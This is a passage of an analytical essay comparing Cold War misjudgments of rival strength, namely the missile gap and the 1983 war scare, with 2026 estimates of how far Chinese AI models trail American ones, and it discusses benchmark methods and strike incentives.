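Sherman Kent, who oversaw the National Intelligence Estimates, admitted in a draft briefing note of February 1961 that the evidence on Soviet missile production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but that they could not refuse because the ICBM was such an important threat.

Part of the error arose because the early forecasts described how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, and readers often took them as predictions of how many it would deploy. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that the latest estimate was the first to describe what the Soviet Union would probably do, but that estimate was still far too high. An expert panel had expected a total of 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, and when it found only 25, it correctly concluded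 that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. But the agencies still derived their forecasts from the output of one or two plants, and assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing.

The SS-6 was a good rocket but a poor weapon, because it was huge, needed extensive support facilities, and could not stay fueled for long. According to Stoertz, analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few while they developed better missiles. Estimates of Chinese AI based on how many chips Chinese factories could make could be wrong in a similar way if the factories ran below capacity or the government was saving its money for a later generation of chips.

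Politicians also compared future Soviet forces with present American ones. The historian John Prados recounted at a JFK Library event that Senator Stuart Symington asked Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, to divide 36 by 12. The 36 came from a forecast of Soviet missiles, and the 12 was the number of Atlas missiles the United States already had. The next day's New York Times reported that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage.

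Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American overestimates. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and in June a CIA paper accepted this as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. He may have known how well the bluff was working. Prados points out that a US Army colonel with access to the National Intelligence Estimates was spying for the Soviet Union.

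The American armed services had their own reasons to accept or reject the bluff. The Air Force made the highest forecasts, since a large Soviet missile force would justify giving it more bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, made the lowest. Their forecasts were the closest to the truth, but other agencies discounted them because of this rivalry and because the head of naval intelligence had a record of underrating Soviet science, having refused to believe in the Soviet atomic bomb for years after the test. The low forecasts also contradicted the belief, held by nearly everyone, that the Soviet Union was preparing to disarm the United States, which it could not do with only a few dozen missiles.

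The lack of evidence for the missiles was easy to dismiss because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. President Dwight Eisenhower had also suspended the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. The Air Force concluded that the missiles were elsewhere, and some of its officers suggested that the Soviet Union was hiding them in barns and monasteries.

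Analysts should have inferred more than this from partial coverage. Suppose, for illustration, that photographs cover 30% of the places where missile sites could be, and that the sites are spread at random. The chance of missing every site is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, if there are ten sites, and 49% if there are two. Photographs showing no sites would therefore be strong evidence against a large force but weak evidence against a small one. The evidence would be weaker if the sites were concealed or clustered in an unphotographed region, but a large programme would have been hard to conceal. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that deploying 500 missiles on the forecast schedule could require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they could find no trace of such an effort.

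### The British comparison

Between 1957 and 1961, British intelligence worked from much the same raw information as the Americans and produced more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs. But its estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain, were relatively poor for most of that period.

Britain and the United States both lacked evidence about Soviet ICBMs and had to guess, and their guesses probably differed because they made different assumptions. Service interests may also have contributed, since Britain was not building ICBMs of its own and its armed forces had less to gain from a high estimate of Soviet numbers. British analysts did well on only one of the two kinds of missile, so their method was not better in general. More likely, their assumptions happened to suit one part of the Soviet programme.

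The Soviet Union first built a much larger force against Europe and other nearby targets than against the United States. American analysts had assumed that it would give priority to weapons that could reach the United States. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, compared with an estimated 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers. They admitted in that month's estimate that they still had difficulty understanding why the Soviet Union had built so many of the shorter-range positions.

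### Satellites and a spy

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph two suspected ICBM complexes, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. In August the first successful mission of CORONA, an American reconnaissance satellite, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground, and analysts needed that coverage to show that a large missile force did not exist.

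Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, began spying for the United States and Britain at about the same time. In spring 1961 he reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM programme was practically non-existent. He also supplied thousands of pages of documents, including secret material on how Soviet missile units operated. Parkinson and Potter write that his testimony weakened the assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely, though it was not enough on its own to settle the question. Signs of a second-generation missile weakened that assumption further. This missile exploded on its launch pad in October 1960, and the Soviet Union began testing the type successfully early the next year.

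In their June 1961 estimate, American intelligence agencies lowered their forecasts but still put the current Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. They said they could not tell whether they had found so few sites because their coverage was poor or because few existed. Satellite photographs taken that summer showed that few existed, and on 21 September the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still dissented.

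### Building more missiles

Fear of falling behind led the United States to arm. According to Bird and Bird, it started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes after Sputnik. The Air Force also dispersed its bombers and planned to keep some in the air, to make a surprise attack less likely to succeed.

American leaders did not attack in response to the supposed gap. The one-shot model predicts this restraint from a frontrunner that doubts it can disarm its rival. However, Eisenhower, who would have made the decision, did not fully share the error. In 1958 he had an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that it had rested on false assumptions about production, and Eisenhower became sceptical of the missile gap too. He could not explain his doubts in public without revealing the U-2.

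Kaplan says that by about March 1961 senior officials understood that any missile gap favoured the United States, yet John F. Kennedy's administration began building 1,000 ICBMs. Kennedy asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara why the country needed so many. According to Naftali, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a major new Soviet programme leaving the United States behind four years later. Officials had corrected their estimate of the lead's size but kept building because they were unsure how long it would last.

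### The first-strike study of 1961

The correction came during a crisis over Berlin, where Khrushchev was trying to force out the Western powers. Fighting there could have led to nuclear war, for which the United States had one main plan, SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that carrying it out in full would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

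In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, dated 5 September 1961, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen objected that SIOP-62 was essentially a response to a Soviet attack and might not suit a war that began over Berlin. As an alternative, he wanted officials to plan a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's few ICBMs and its other intercontinental forces. According to the National Security Archive, he hoped to kill fewer people, give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities and reduce their desire for revenge. He recognised that the plan was risky.

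Kaysen wrote 16 days before the agencies issued their revised estimate, but the summer's satellite photographs were already available. A small attack made sense only if the Soviet Union had few missiles and the United States knew where they were. In this case, learning that the United States was further ahead than it had thought made a disarming strike look more feasible, as the strike model predicts. This is only weak evidence for the model, because the Berlin crisis was reason enough to review the war plan. Kaysen was also offering a less destructive option for use once a confrontation had turned violent, not arguing for preventive war.

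Even a few missiles are hard to destroy with certainty. If an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, it has a 66% chance of destroying all four that existed, but only a 35% chance against 10 and a 7% chance against 25. The September estimate of 10 to 25 was still too high, which made a strike look less attractive than it would have with perfect information. The Soviet Union also had bombers, and any surviving shorter-range missiles could have devastated western Europe.

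According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy knew about the first-strike plan but was more interested in preventing the use of nuclear weapons. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, opposed limited nuclear options over Berlin and expected American superiority to make Moscow back down. He saw the lead as bargaining power that the United States could use without attacking.

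On 20 July 1961, military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a surprise attack. The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) infers from a memo of the meeting that some of them expected the United States to have enough missile superiority for a successful first strike in late 1963. If this interpretation of a single record is right, they had a reason to wait, but they misjudged how the balance would change. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had more than 100 operational ICBM launchers, some in hardened silos. An attack with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher would have had practically no chance of destroying them all. The United States could lose the ability to disarm its rival even while adding to its own arsenal.

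### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

In October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech that the United States was ahead. Naftali argues that this disclosure pushed Khrushchev towards the Cuban missile crisis a year later, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba.

Naftali's evidence comes from records of the Soviet leadership's meetings. Khrushchev told his colleagues that war was now possible, and that the Americans would use their strength to extract concessions, as he had tried to do with his bluff. Naftali had expected such a discovery to make a weaker state more cautious, but Khrushchev increased pressure on the United States around the world, hoping to deter it by frightening it. Naftali also finds it odd that nobody in Washington seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately, although Kennedy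 and his brother had a secret channel to him.

Gilpatric's speech may not have been decisive. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, and he could have learned from the press that the Americans knew too. On 25 September, weeks before the speech, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported that the new American estimate was well under 50 ICBMs. Khrushchev had also been making threats over Berlin while he thought his bluff was working, so the speech did not start his risk-taking. And he had other motives in Cuba, including protecting its government after the American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961.

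The real imbalance also gave Khrushchev a motive to put missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had only 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, but it had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach American cities from there. This shortage of ICBMs would have existed even if Gilpatric had said nothing, but his speech probably made it more urgent. Khrushchev had less need of missiles within range while Americans overestimated his arsenal, and an official announcement was harder for him to ignore than a newspaper column.

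## Soviet estimates of an American first strike

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, compared with a few dozen ICBM launchers at the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Some of its leaders still came to fear that the United States could destroy most of this arsenal in a surprise attack. In this case the rival may have misjudged the lead, and its likely error was to overrate the frontrunner's ability to disarm it. The fullest American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the US government kept secret until 2015. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials.

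### What a disarming strike would have required

To disarm the Soviet Union, the United States would have had to destroy its missiles, submarines and bombers before Soviet leaders could use them. Much of the force was vulnerable because no bombers stood ready on runways, and only 15 to 18% of the ballistic missile submarines were normally on patrol or on their way to patrol areas. The exception was the ICBMs in silos, which carried roughly 4,500 warheads and could nearly all launch within minutes of an order.

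An American attack on the silos could therefore succeed only if it reached them before the launch order did. According to the Board, probably no more than three Soviet leaders could authorise a launch, and missile crews could not fire without codes that these leaders controlled. After confirming an attack, the leaders would have had about ten minutes to confer and decide. An attack that killed them before they gave the order might have prevented the launch.

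Until the early 1980s, Soviet radars would have given about 13 minutes' warning of American ICBMs and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles. New radars and satellites raised the warning to about 30 minutes for ICBMs and a little over 15 for submarine-launched missiles aimed at Moscow. Then, in late 1983, the United States began to deploy the Pershing II, a fast and accurate ballistic missile, in West Germany. By Soviet calculations, it cut the warning to about 8 minutes, which was less than the leaders needed.

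### Which fears were justified

The 8-minute figure was based on an overestimate of the Pershing II's range. Warsaw Pact sources put the range at 2,500 km, enough to reach command bunkers around Moscow, but it was actually 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases. NATO said it was deploying the missile to counter the SS-20, a Soviet missile that threatened Europe, but many in Moscow saw the Pershing II as a first-strike weapon. Soviet officials had a motive to exaggerate, because they were campaigning to stop the deployment. However, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, also stressed the missile's short flight time in secret instructions to its officers in February 1983, so the worry was not just propaganda.

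Soviet officials also feared weapons that the United States had announced but not yet deployed. Two new missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, were expected to be accurate enough to destroy hardened silos. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, might then stop any Soviet missiles that survived. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), writes that Warsaw Pact leaders imagined the United States using all three to attack with impunity. Reagan thought the shield might take 20 years or more to develop. These fears were about how large the American lead would become. Many Soviet officials accepted that in 1983 each side could still destroy the other.

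The fear for Soviet submarines was better founded. Moscow learned from a spy ring in the US Navy how successfully the Americans were tracking them. The United States kept this advantage secret, and without its spies the Soviet Union would probably have underrated it. But tracking submarines is easier than sinking them all at once, and a single survivor could have destroyed several cities. Secrecy also left Soviet planners to guess what else the Americans could do. A frontrunner in AI that hides its best cyber tools likewise leaves its rival to guess, and the rival may overestimate what the frontrunner can do.

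The Board used American computer simulations to estimate what Soviet planners might have expected from a surprise attack. In the simulations, the surviving Soviet forces could have delivered about 1,500 warheads, only a quarter of the 6,100 they needed to achieve their wartime objectives. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in September 1983 that the defender would always keep enough weapons to inflict "unacceptable damage". He was trying to deter Washington, but the 1,500 remaining warheads support his claim. Soviet planners could have been right that an American strike would cripple their forces and still have overrated the chance that an American president would order one.

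Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB until 1982 and then the country, gave two different accounts of the danger. In May 1981 he told a KGB conference that the Reagan administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. Two months later he told Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi, the East German security service, that the United States was not willing to start a war but wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate" without one. He may have exaggerated to the conference to make his officers more vigilant. If his remark to Mielke was closer to his real view, he mainly feared that the United States would use its lead to extract concessions, as Khrushchev had feared in 1961.

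### Operation RYAN

At the May conference, Andropov made advance warning of a nuclear attack the KGB's highest priority. The effort became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Headquarters told its officers in NATO countries that an attack would follow 7 to 10 days after a preliminary decision, so they had to look for signs of that decision. They also had to report every two weeks, even if they found nothing.

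The signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, museums packing away their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. Preparations for nuclear war might produce all of these signs, but most also have ordinary causes. Suppose officers watch for 100 signs, each with a 5% chance of appearing in any two weeks for innocent reasons. An average report would then contain five signs of war, and fewer than one report in a hundred would contain none. To recognise real danger, analysts needed to know how many signs to expect in peacetime, but the reports they received seldom included any context.

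KGB officers in London did not believe that an attack was close, but they sent headquarters what it asked for. In March 1984 they turned a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise into a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. Headquarters singled out a report on a local blood donor campaign for praise. The Board describes a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. However, these examples all date from after the Able Archer exercise, so they are not evidence that the cycle caused a crisis in November 1983.

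American agencies may have reinforced Soviet fears of a first strike. The FBI noted that some double agents under American control had given the Soviets material that could suggest the United States meant to attack first.

### The KGB's computer model

The KGB used a computer model to compare the overall power of the two countries. It had 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The model fixed American power at 100. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70, and in critical danger below 40. In 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45.

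A score for overall power is a poor guide to the danger of a disarming strike, which depends on how many weapons would survive and whether anyone could order their use. The Soviet score could fall because the economy weakened, even if no missile became more vulnerable, and it might hardly change if better American submarine tracking exposed many missiles to attack. Similarly, a government could not tell from an index of national AI power, combining chips, researchers and investment, whether its rival could disable its data centres.

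The Board repeats a claim from a redacted source that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of its score falling below 40. It calls this attack preemptive, but an attack prompted by a low score, without warning of an American strike, would have been closer to a preventive one. The Board found no sign that the model was part of a military plan, or that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had made plans based on its results.

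Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983 and far from ready to guide policy. In early October, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the KGB had not yet made the fundamental decisions about RYAN. The list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, thought the effort a "burdensome waste of time".

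The two accounts may partly describe different systems. The Board's model tracked the long-term balance of power, while most of Miles's documents concern a system that the Warsaw Pact was building to detect an imminent attack. The KGB could have been using the model before it finished the detection system. Even so, Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that Soviet leaders would have started a nuclear war in 1983 because of a computer's warning.

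### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. Relations were already tense. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board in September, and the first Pershing IIs were due to arrive within weeks.

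NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version had new features. Commanders tested new procedures for releasing weapons and simulated moving their forces through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that in the wider series of exercises that autumn, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. According to the National Security Archive, several of the unusual features matched items on the KGB's list of signs of an attack. To reduce the risk of alarm, American officials kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise.

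The Soviet military reacted more strongly than in earlier years. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided not to raise American readiness. The Board judged his decision correct but said he had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told officers like him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

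The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise really worried the Soviet Union, and thought some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt or retaliate against a NATO strike. It also admitted that the depth of the worry was hard to gauge, and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. Other American analysts had been less alarmed. A CIA paper of December 1983, described by the National Security Archive, said Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon. In 1984 the intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict.

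Miles reaches much the same conclusion from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet sources. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. The story of a near-war comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, and no one has found the urgent telegram he described.

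Miles also points out that in September a Soviet warning system had falsely reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Miles takes this as a sign that commanders did not expect an attack. It could also show that they distrusted a new system. Either way, they did not treat a single alarm as proof of an attack.

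Miles also argues that frightened leaders would not have ended the Warsaw Pact's alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use. This argument is weaker, because the Board says the flight suspension lasted until 10 November, and Miles says elsewhere that the exercise involved nuclear use throughout 7 to 11 November. Historians have also disagreed about when the exercise began. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, corrects an account that dated it from 2 November.

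Interviews with former Soviet officials by John Hines and colleagues in the early 1990s help to explain how officials could fear that the United States was acquiring the ability to strike first without expecting it to attack during Able Archer. Miles draws on these interviews for the finding that officials saw the new, more accurate American missiles as a means of disarming their country. But General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, is quoted by Miles as remembering great tension in 1983 but saying that nobody believed an attack was likely. Another General Staff officer, Gelii Batenin, said Soviet monitors listened to NATO's nuclear communications every hour and expected to recognise a real order.

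These witnesses may not be reliable. Soviet officers had reason to deny that an exercise had fooled them, and Gordievsky had reason to stress the importance of his warnings. Many of the other interviews Miles uses took place in 2007, more than 20 years after the events. Andropov and his defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, two of the few people who could have authorised a nuclear attack, both died in 1984, before anyone could interview them about what happened.

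The documents also have gaps, because Russia has never opened the KGB archives to scholars generally, and files from Berlin or Prague may not record what Moscow believed. The Board had to infer Soviet beliefs largely from Western intelligence, and censors have removed much of its evidence. It also did not systematically compare Soviet moves with secret American military activity, so it could not tell whether some apparent overreactions were responses to that activity.

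On balance, the evidence suggests that some commanders took serious precautions but the political leadership did not expect an attack. Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness. The Politburo's lack of interest is hard to explain if its members thought nuclear war might be days away. It is also better evidence than later denials, because nobody staged it to protect a reputation.

Even if the Board overestimated the danger, its criticism of American analysts would still be useful. It argued that they should have given each explanation of Soviet behaviour a probability and considered the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival's talk of war is propaganda and a 20% chance that it is sincere. If ignoring a sincere fear does 100 units of harm and responding to propaganda does 10, ignoring the talk does 20 units of harm on average and responding does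 8. In that case, the frontrunner should try to reassure its rival, even though the rival is probably bluffing.

### Faster retaliation

The Soviet Union responded to the supposed danger by preparing to launch more quickly. Before 1980, submarines on duty had to be able to fire their missiles within four hours of an order. By some point between 1982 and 1985, they could fire within 20 minutes. Bomber crews practised taking off as soon as they were warned of an attack, and in January 1983 the armed forces introduced a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress.

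Faster launches made it harder for the United States to destroy Soviet weapons before Soviet leaders could use them, but they also left less time to discover that a warning was false. The Soviet Union could therefore have made an accidental war more likely by overestimating the American ability to disarm it, even without deciding to attack first.

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a backup command system that entered service in the mid-1980s. It could pass launch orders to surviving missiles even if an attack had killed the leaders in Moscow. A system like this can reduce the pressure to decide hastily, since leaders who trust it can wait for proof of an attack without losing their ability to retaliate.

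Soviet plans still allowed for preemption. A secret agreement that Leonid Brezhnev, Andropov's predecessor, signed with Warsaw Pact leaders in August 1981 included a scenario in which Soviet forces struck first to forestall an American surprise attack. But the Soviet Union never carried out such a strike. American submarines could have retaliated even after a successful Soviet strike, so attacking first was a much worse option for Soviet leaders than for the fearful rival in the earlier example, which did so at a 40% chance of being disarmed. If attacking first had been 95% as bad for them as being disarmed, they would have needed to be more than 95% sure that an American strike was coming. They could therefore greatly overestimate the chance of an American strike and still have good reason to wait.

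## What measurements say about the gap between American and Chinese AI

Outsiders can compare American and Chinese AI by testing the models, because companies in both countries release many of them. This is better evidence than Cold War analysts had when they judged a rival's strength from photographs, spies and other indirect signs. Even so, estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to nine months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method.

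### How researchers measure the gap

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 came out about five months after the best available models had passed its score. At its release, it was also 6 points behind the best American model. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap in score to nearly 8 points but barely changed the gap in time.

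Epoch AI averaged such gaps day by day and found that the best open-weight models were, on average, four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. Under a stricter rule that the open-weight model must score higher, the gap was six months.

Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, which covers 2023 to 2025 and treats models within one point of each other as equal, found that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Epoch AI's later estimate of 4 months for open-weight models doesn't show that China is catching up, because the two estimates use different rules. Its earlier estimate for open-weight models, covering 2023 to October 2025, was 3 months, which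 suggests that the open-weight gap has grown slightly.

CAISI runs Chinese models on servers it controls and treats AI models like students taking an exam. In its statistical model, an AI model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them are not public, so developers could not easily train for them. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall. On cyber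 tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes a similar comparison for cyber skills only, using two kinds of test. The first gives models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier on these. The second has models attack simulated computer networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

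The Arena leaderboard ranks models by asking people to choose between their answers, while Artificial Analysis ranks them by an index that combines many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converts an open model's score into a lag in months by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. GLM-5.2 had 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 60.

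Developers also publish their own comparisons, and they choose which tests to include. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that Moonshot AI published 35 test results for Kimi K3. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Two later figures come from the press. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at around 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave a projection rather than a test result, saying that tighter rules on chip rental and new defences against distillation might produce a gap of up to nine months.

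### Estimates from 2026

The table lists the main estimates. The month is when each estimate appeared, except for the GLM-5.3 figure, which dates from some time between September and late November.

| Month | Models compared | Chinese or open-weight models behind by | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 and American frontier | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek's own statement, reported by The Cipher Brief |
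| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | About 2 months | DeepSeek's test results, as read by CAISI |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | About 8 months | Tests in five fields by CAISI |
| May | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Index of Epoch AI |
| June | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | Artificial Analysis index, converted by yaroslavvb |
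| July | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | Tests by CAISI |
| July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tests by UK AISI |
| September | Open-weight models and frontier | 3 to 6 months | Mozilla estimate, reported by Tom's Hardware |
| October | Best Chinese and American models | About 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by China Daily |
| By November | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI comparison, reported by Tom's Hardware |
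| November | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months | Projection by Tom's Hardware |

Officials gave similar figures. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June that the United States led by six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Andrew Strait of UK AISI put open-source models five to seven months behind that same month, according to Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026).

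### Why the estimates differ

Estimates made within weeks of DeepSeek V4 Pro's release put it two months, three to six months, or eight months behind American models. These estimates measured the same model, so they must differ because of the choice of tests, not China's progress. In DeepSeek's published tests, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In CAISI's tests, it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics competitions by 1 to 5 percentage points. But it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 46% to 63% on abstract puzzles that are mostly hidden from developers.

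Part of the reason is that developers tune their models to public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice and says many companies buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public tests show. That correction would bring Epoch AI's estimate of four months close to CAISI's eight.

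The post also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because researchers who rent a Chinese model from an outside host may get a badly configured version. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of the developer's results. Small choices in how a test is run can still affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lost 5 to 10% on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and UK AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do.

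Measurements disagree partly because the gap varies by skill. Kimi K3 beat every American model in Arena's test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). When UK AISI and CAISI asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models.

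For a government considering a disarming strike, the cyber results matter more than the web design results because they are better evidence of its chance of getting into the rival's systems. They are still a rough guide, because Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single test and the simulated network had no defenders, while a national AI programme would have many.

The figures also depend on when the gap is measured. CAISI and UK AISI compare a Chinese model with older American ones as of the Chinese model's release date, when the gap is smallest. A model that is four months behind on release falls another month behind each month until a better Chinese model replaces it. Epoch AI's daily averages include this widening. If Chinese developers released a better model every four months, each four months behind on release, the average gap would be about six months.

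### Points, percentages and months

Dividing the gap in index points by the frontrunner's annual pace gives the gap in years, which can then be converted to months. Epoch AI's scores for the best models rose from 130 in June 2024 to 159 in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. At a rounded pace of 15 points a year, a rival that is 9 points behind is about 7 months behind (9 ÷ 15 × 12 = 7.2). If the pace were 30 points a year, the same gap would be 3.6 months.

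A rival can therefore appear to catch up when its lag is measured in months, even if the gap in capability hasn't narrowed. The capability gap can also grow while the lag stays the same. If the pace of American progress doubled and China stayed 7.2 months behind, the gap would grow from 9 points to 18. A government that tracked only months would see a stable lead, though its advantage in a cyber operation might have become much larger.

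Converting a gap in points into time requires the pace at which the frontrunner gained those points, not its current pace. If a new model puts the frontrunner 9 points ahead of a rival that had been level, the rival is one day behind a day later. If neither side releases another model for six months, the rival is then six months behind, although the gap is still 9 points.

Small revisions to an index can also move an estimate by months. In the scores Epoch AI used to compare the two countries, no Chinese model had come within a point of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so China was about seven and a half months behind when DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. In Epoch AI's later scores, V3.2 is 1.9 points higher and within a point of o3. The first model clearly ahead of V3.2 is then GPT-5, released in August, which cuts the gap to about four months.

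Percentages are harder still to interpret, because they depend on where a scale starts. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores only 20% lower on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5.5, released three years later. On that index, a 3% gap today would be almost 5 points, or about four months of progress. The 3% figure that China Daily reported is therefore compatible with a lead of several months, although it sounds like a tie.

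A saturated test, one that the best models have nearly mastered, hides even more. CAISI gave models problems from a high-school mathematics tournament, and GPT-5.5 solved 99% while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96%. The odds of success (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were 99 for GPT-5.5 and 24 for DeepSeek, a ratio of about 4. On the private software test, scores of 78% and 44% give a ratio of about 4.5. Measured by this ratio, the gap of 3 percentage points on the easy test is nearly as large as the gap of 34 points on the hard one.

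The easy test is also less reliable. It has only 58 problems, so a 3-point gap is about two wrong answers and could be luck. Estimating the difficulty of each task, as CAISI's method does, only partly fixes this, because a test that every good model passes reveals little about which is best.

### What outsiders cannot see

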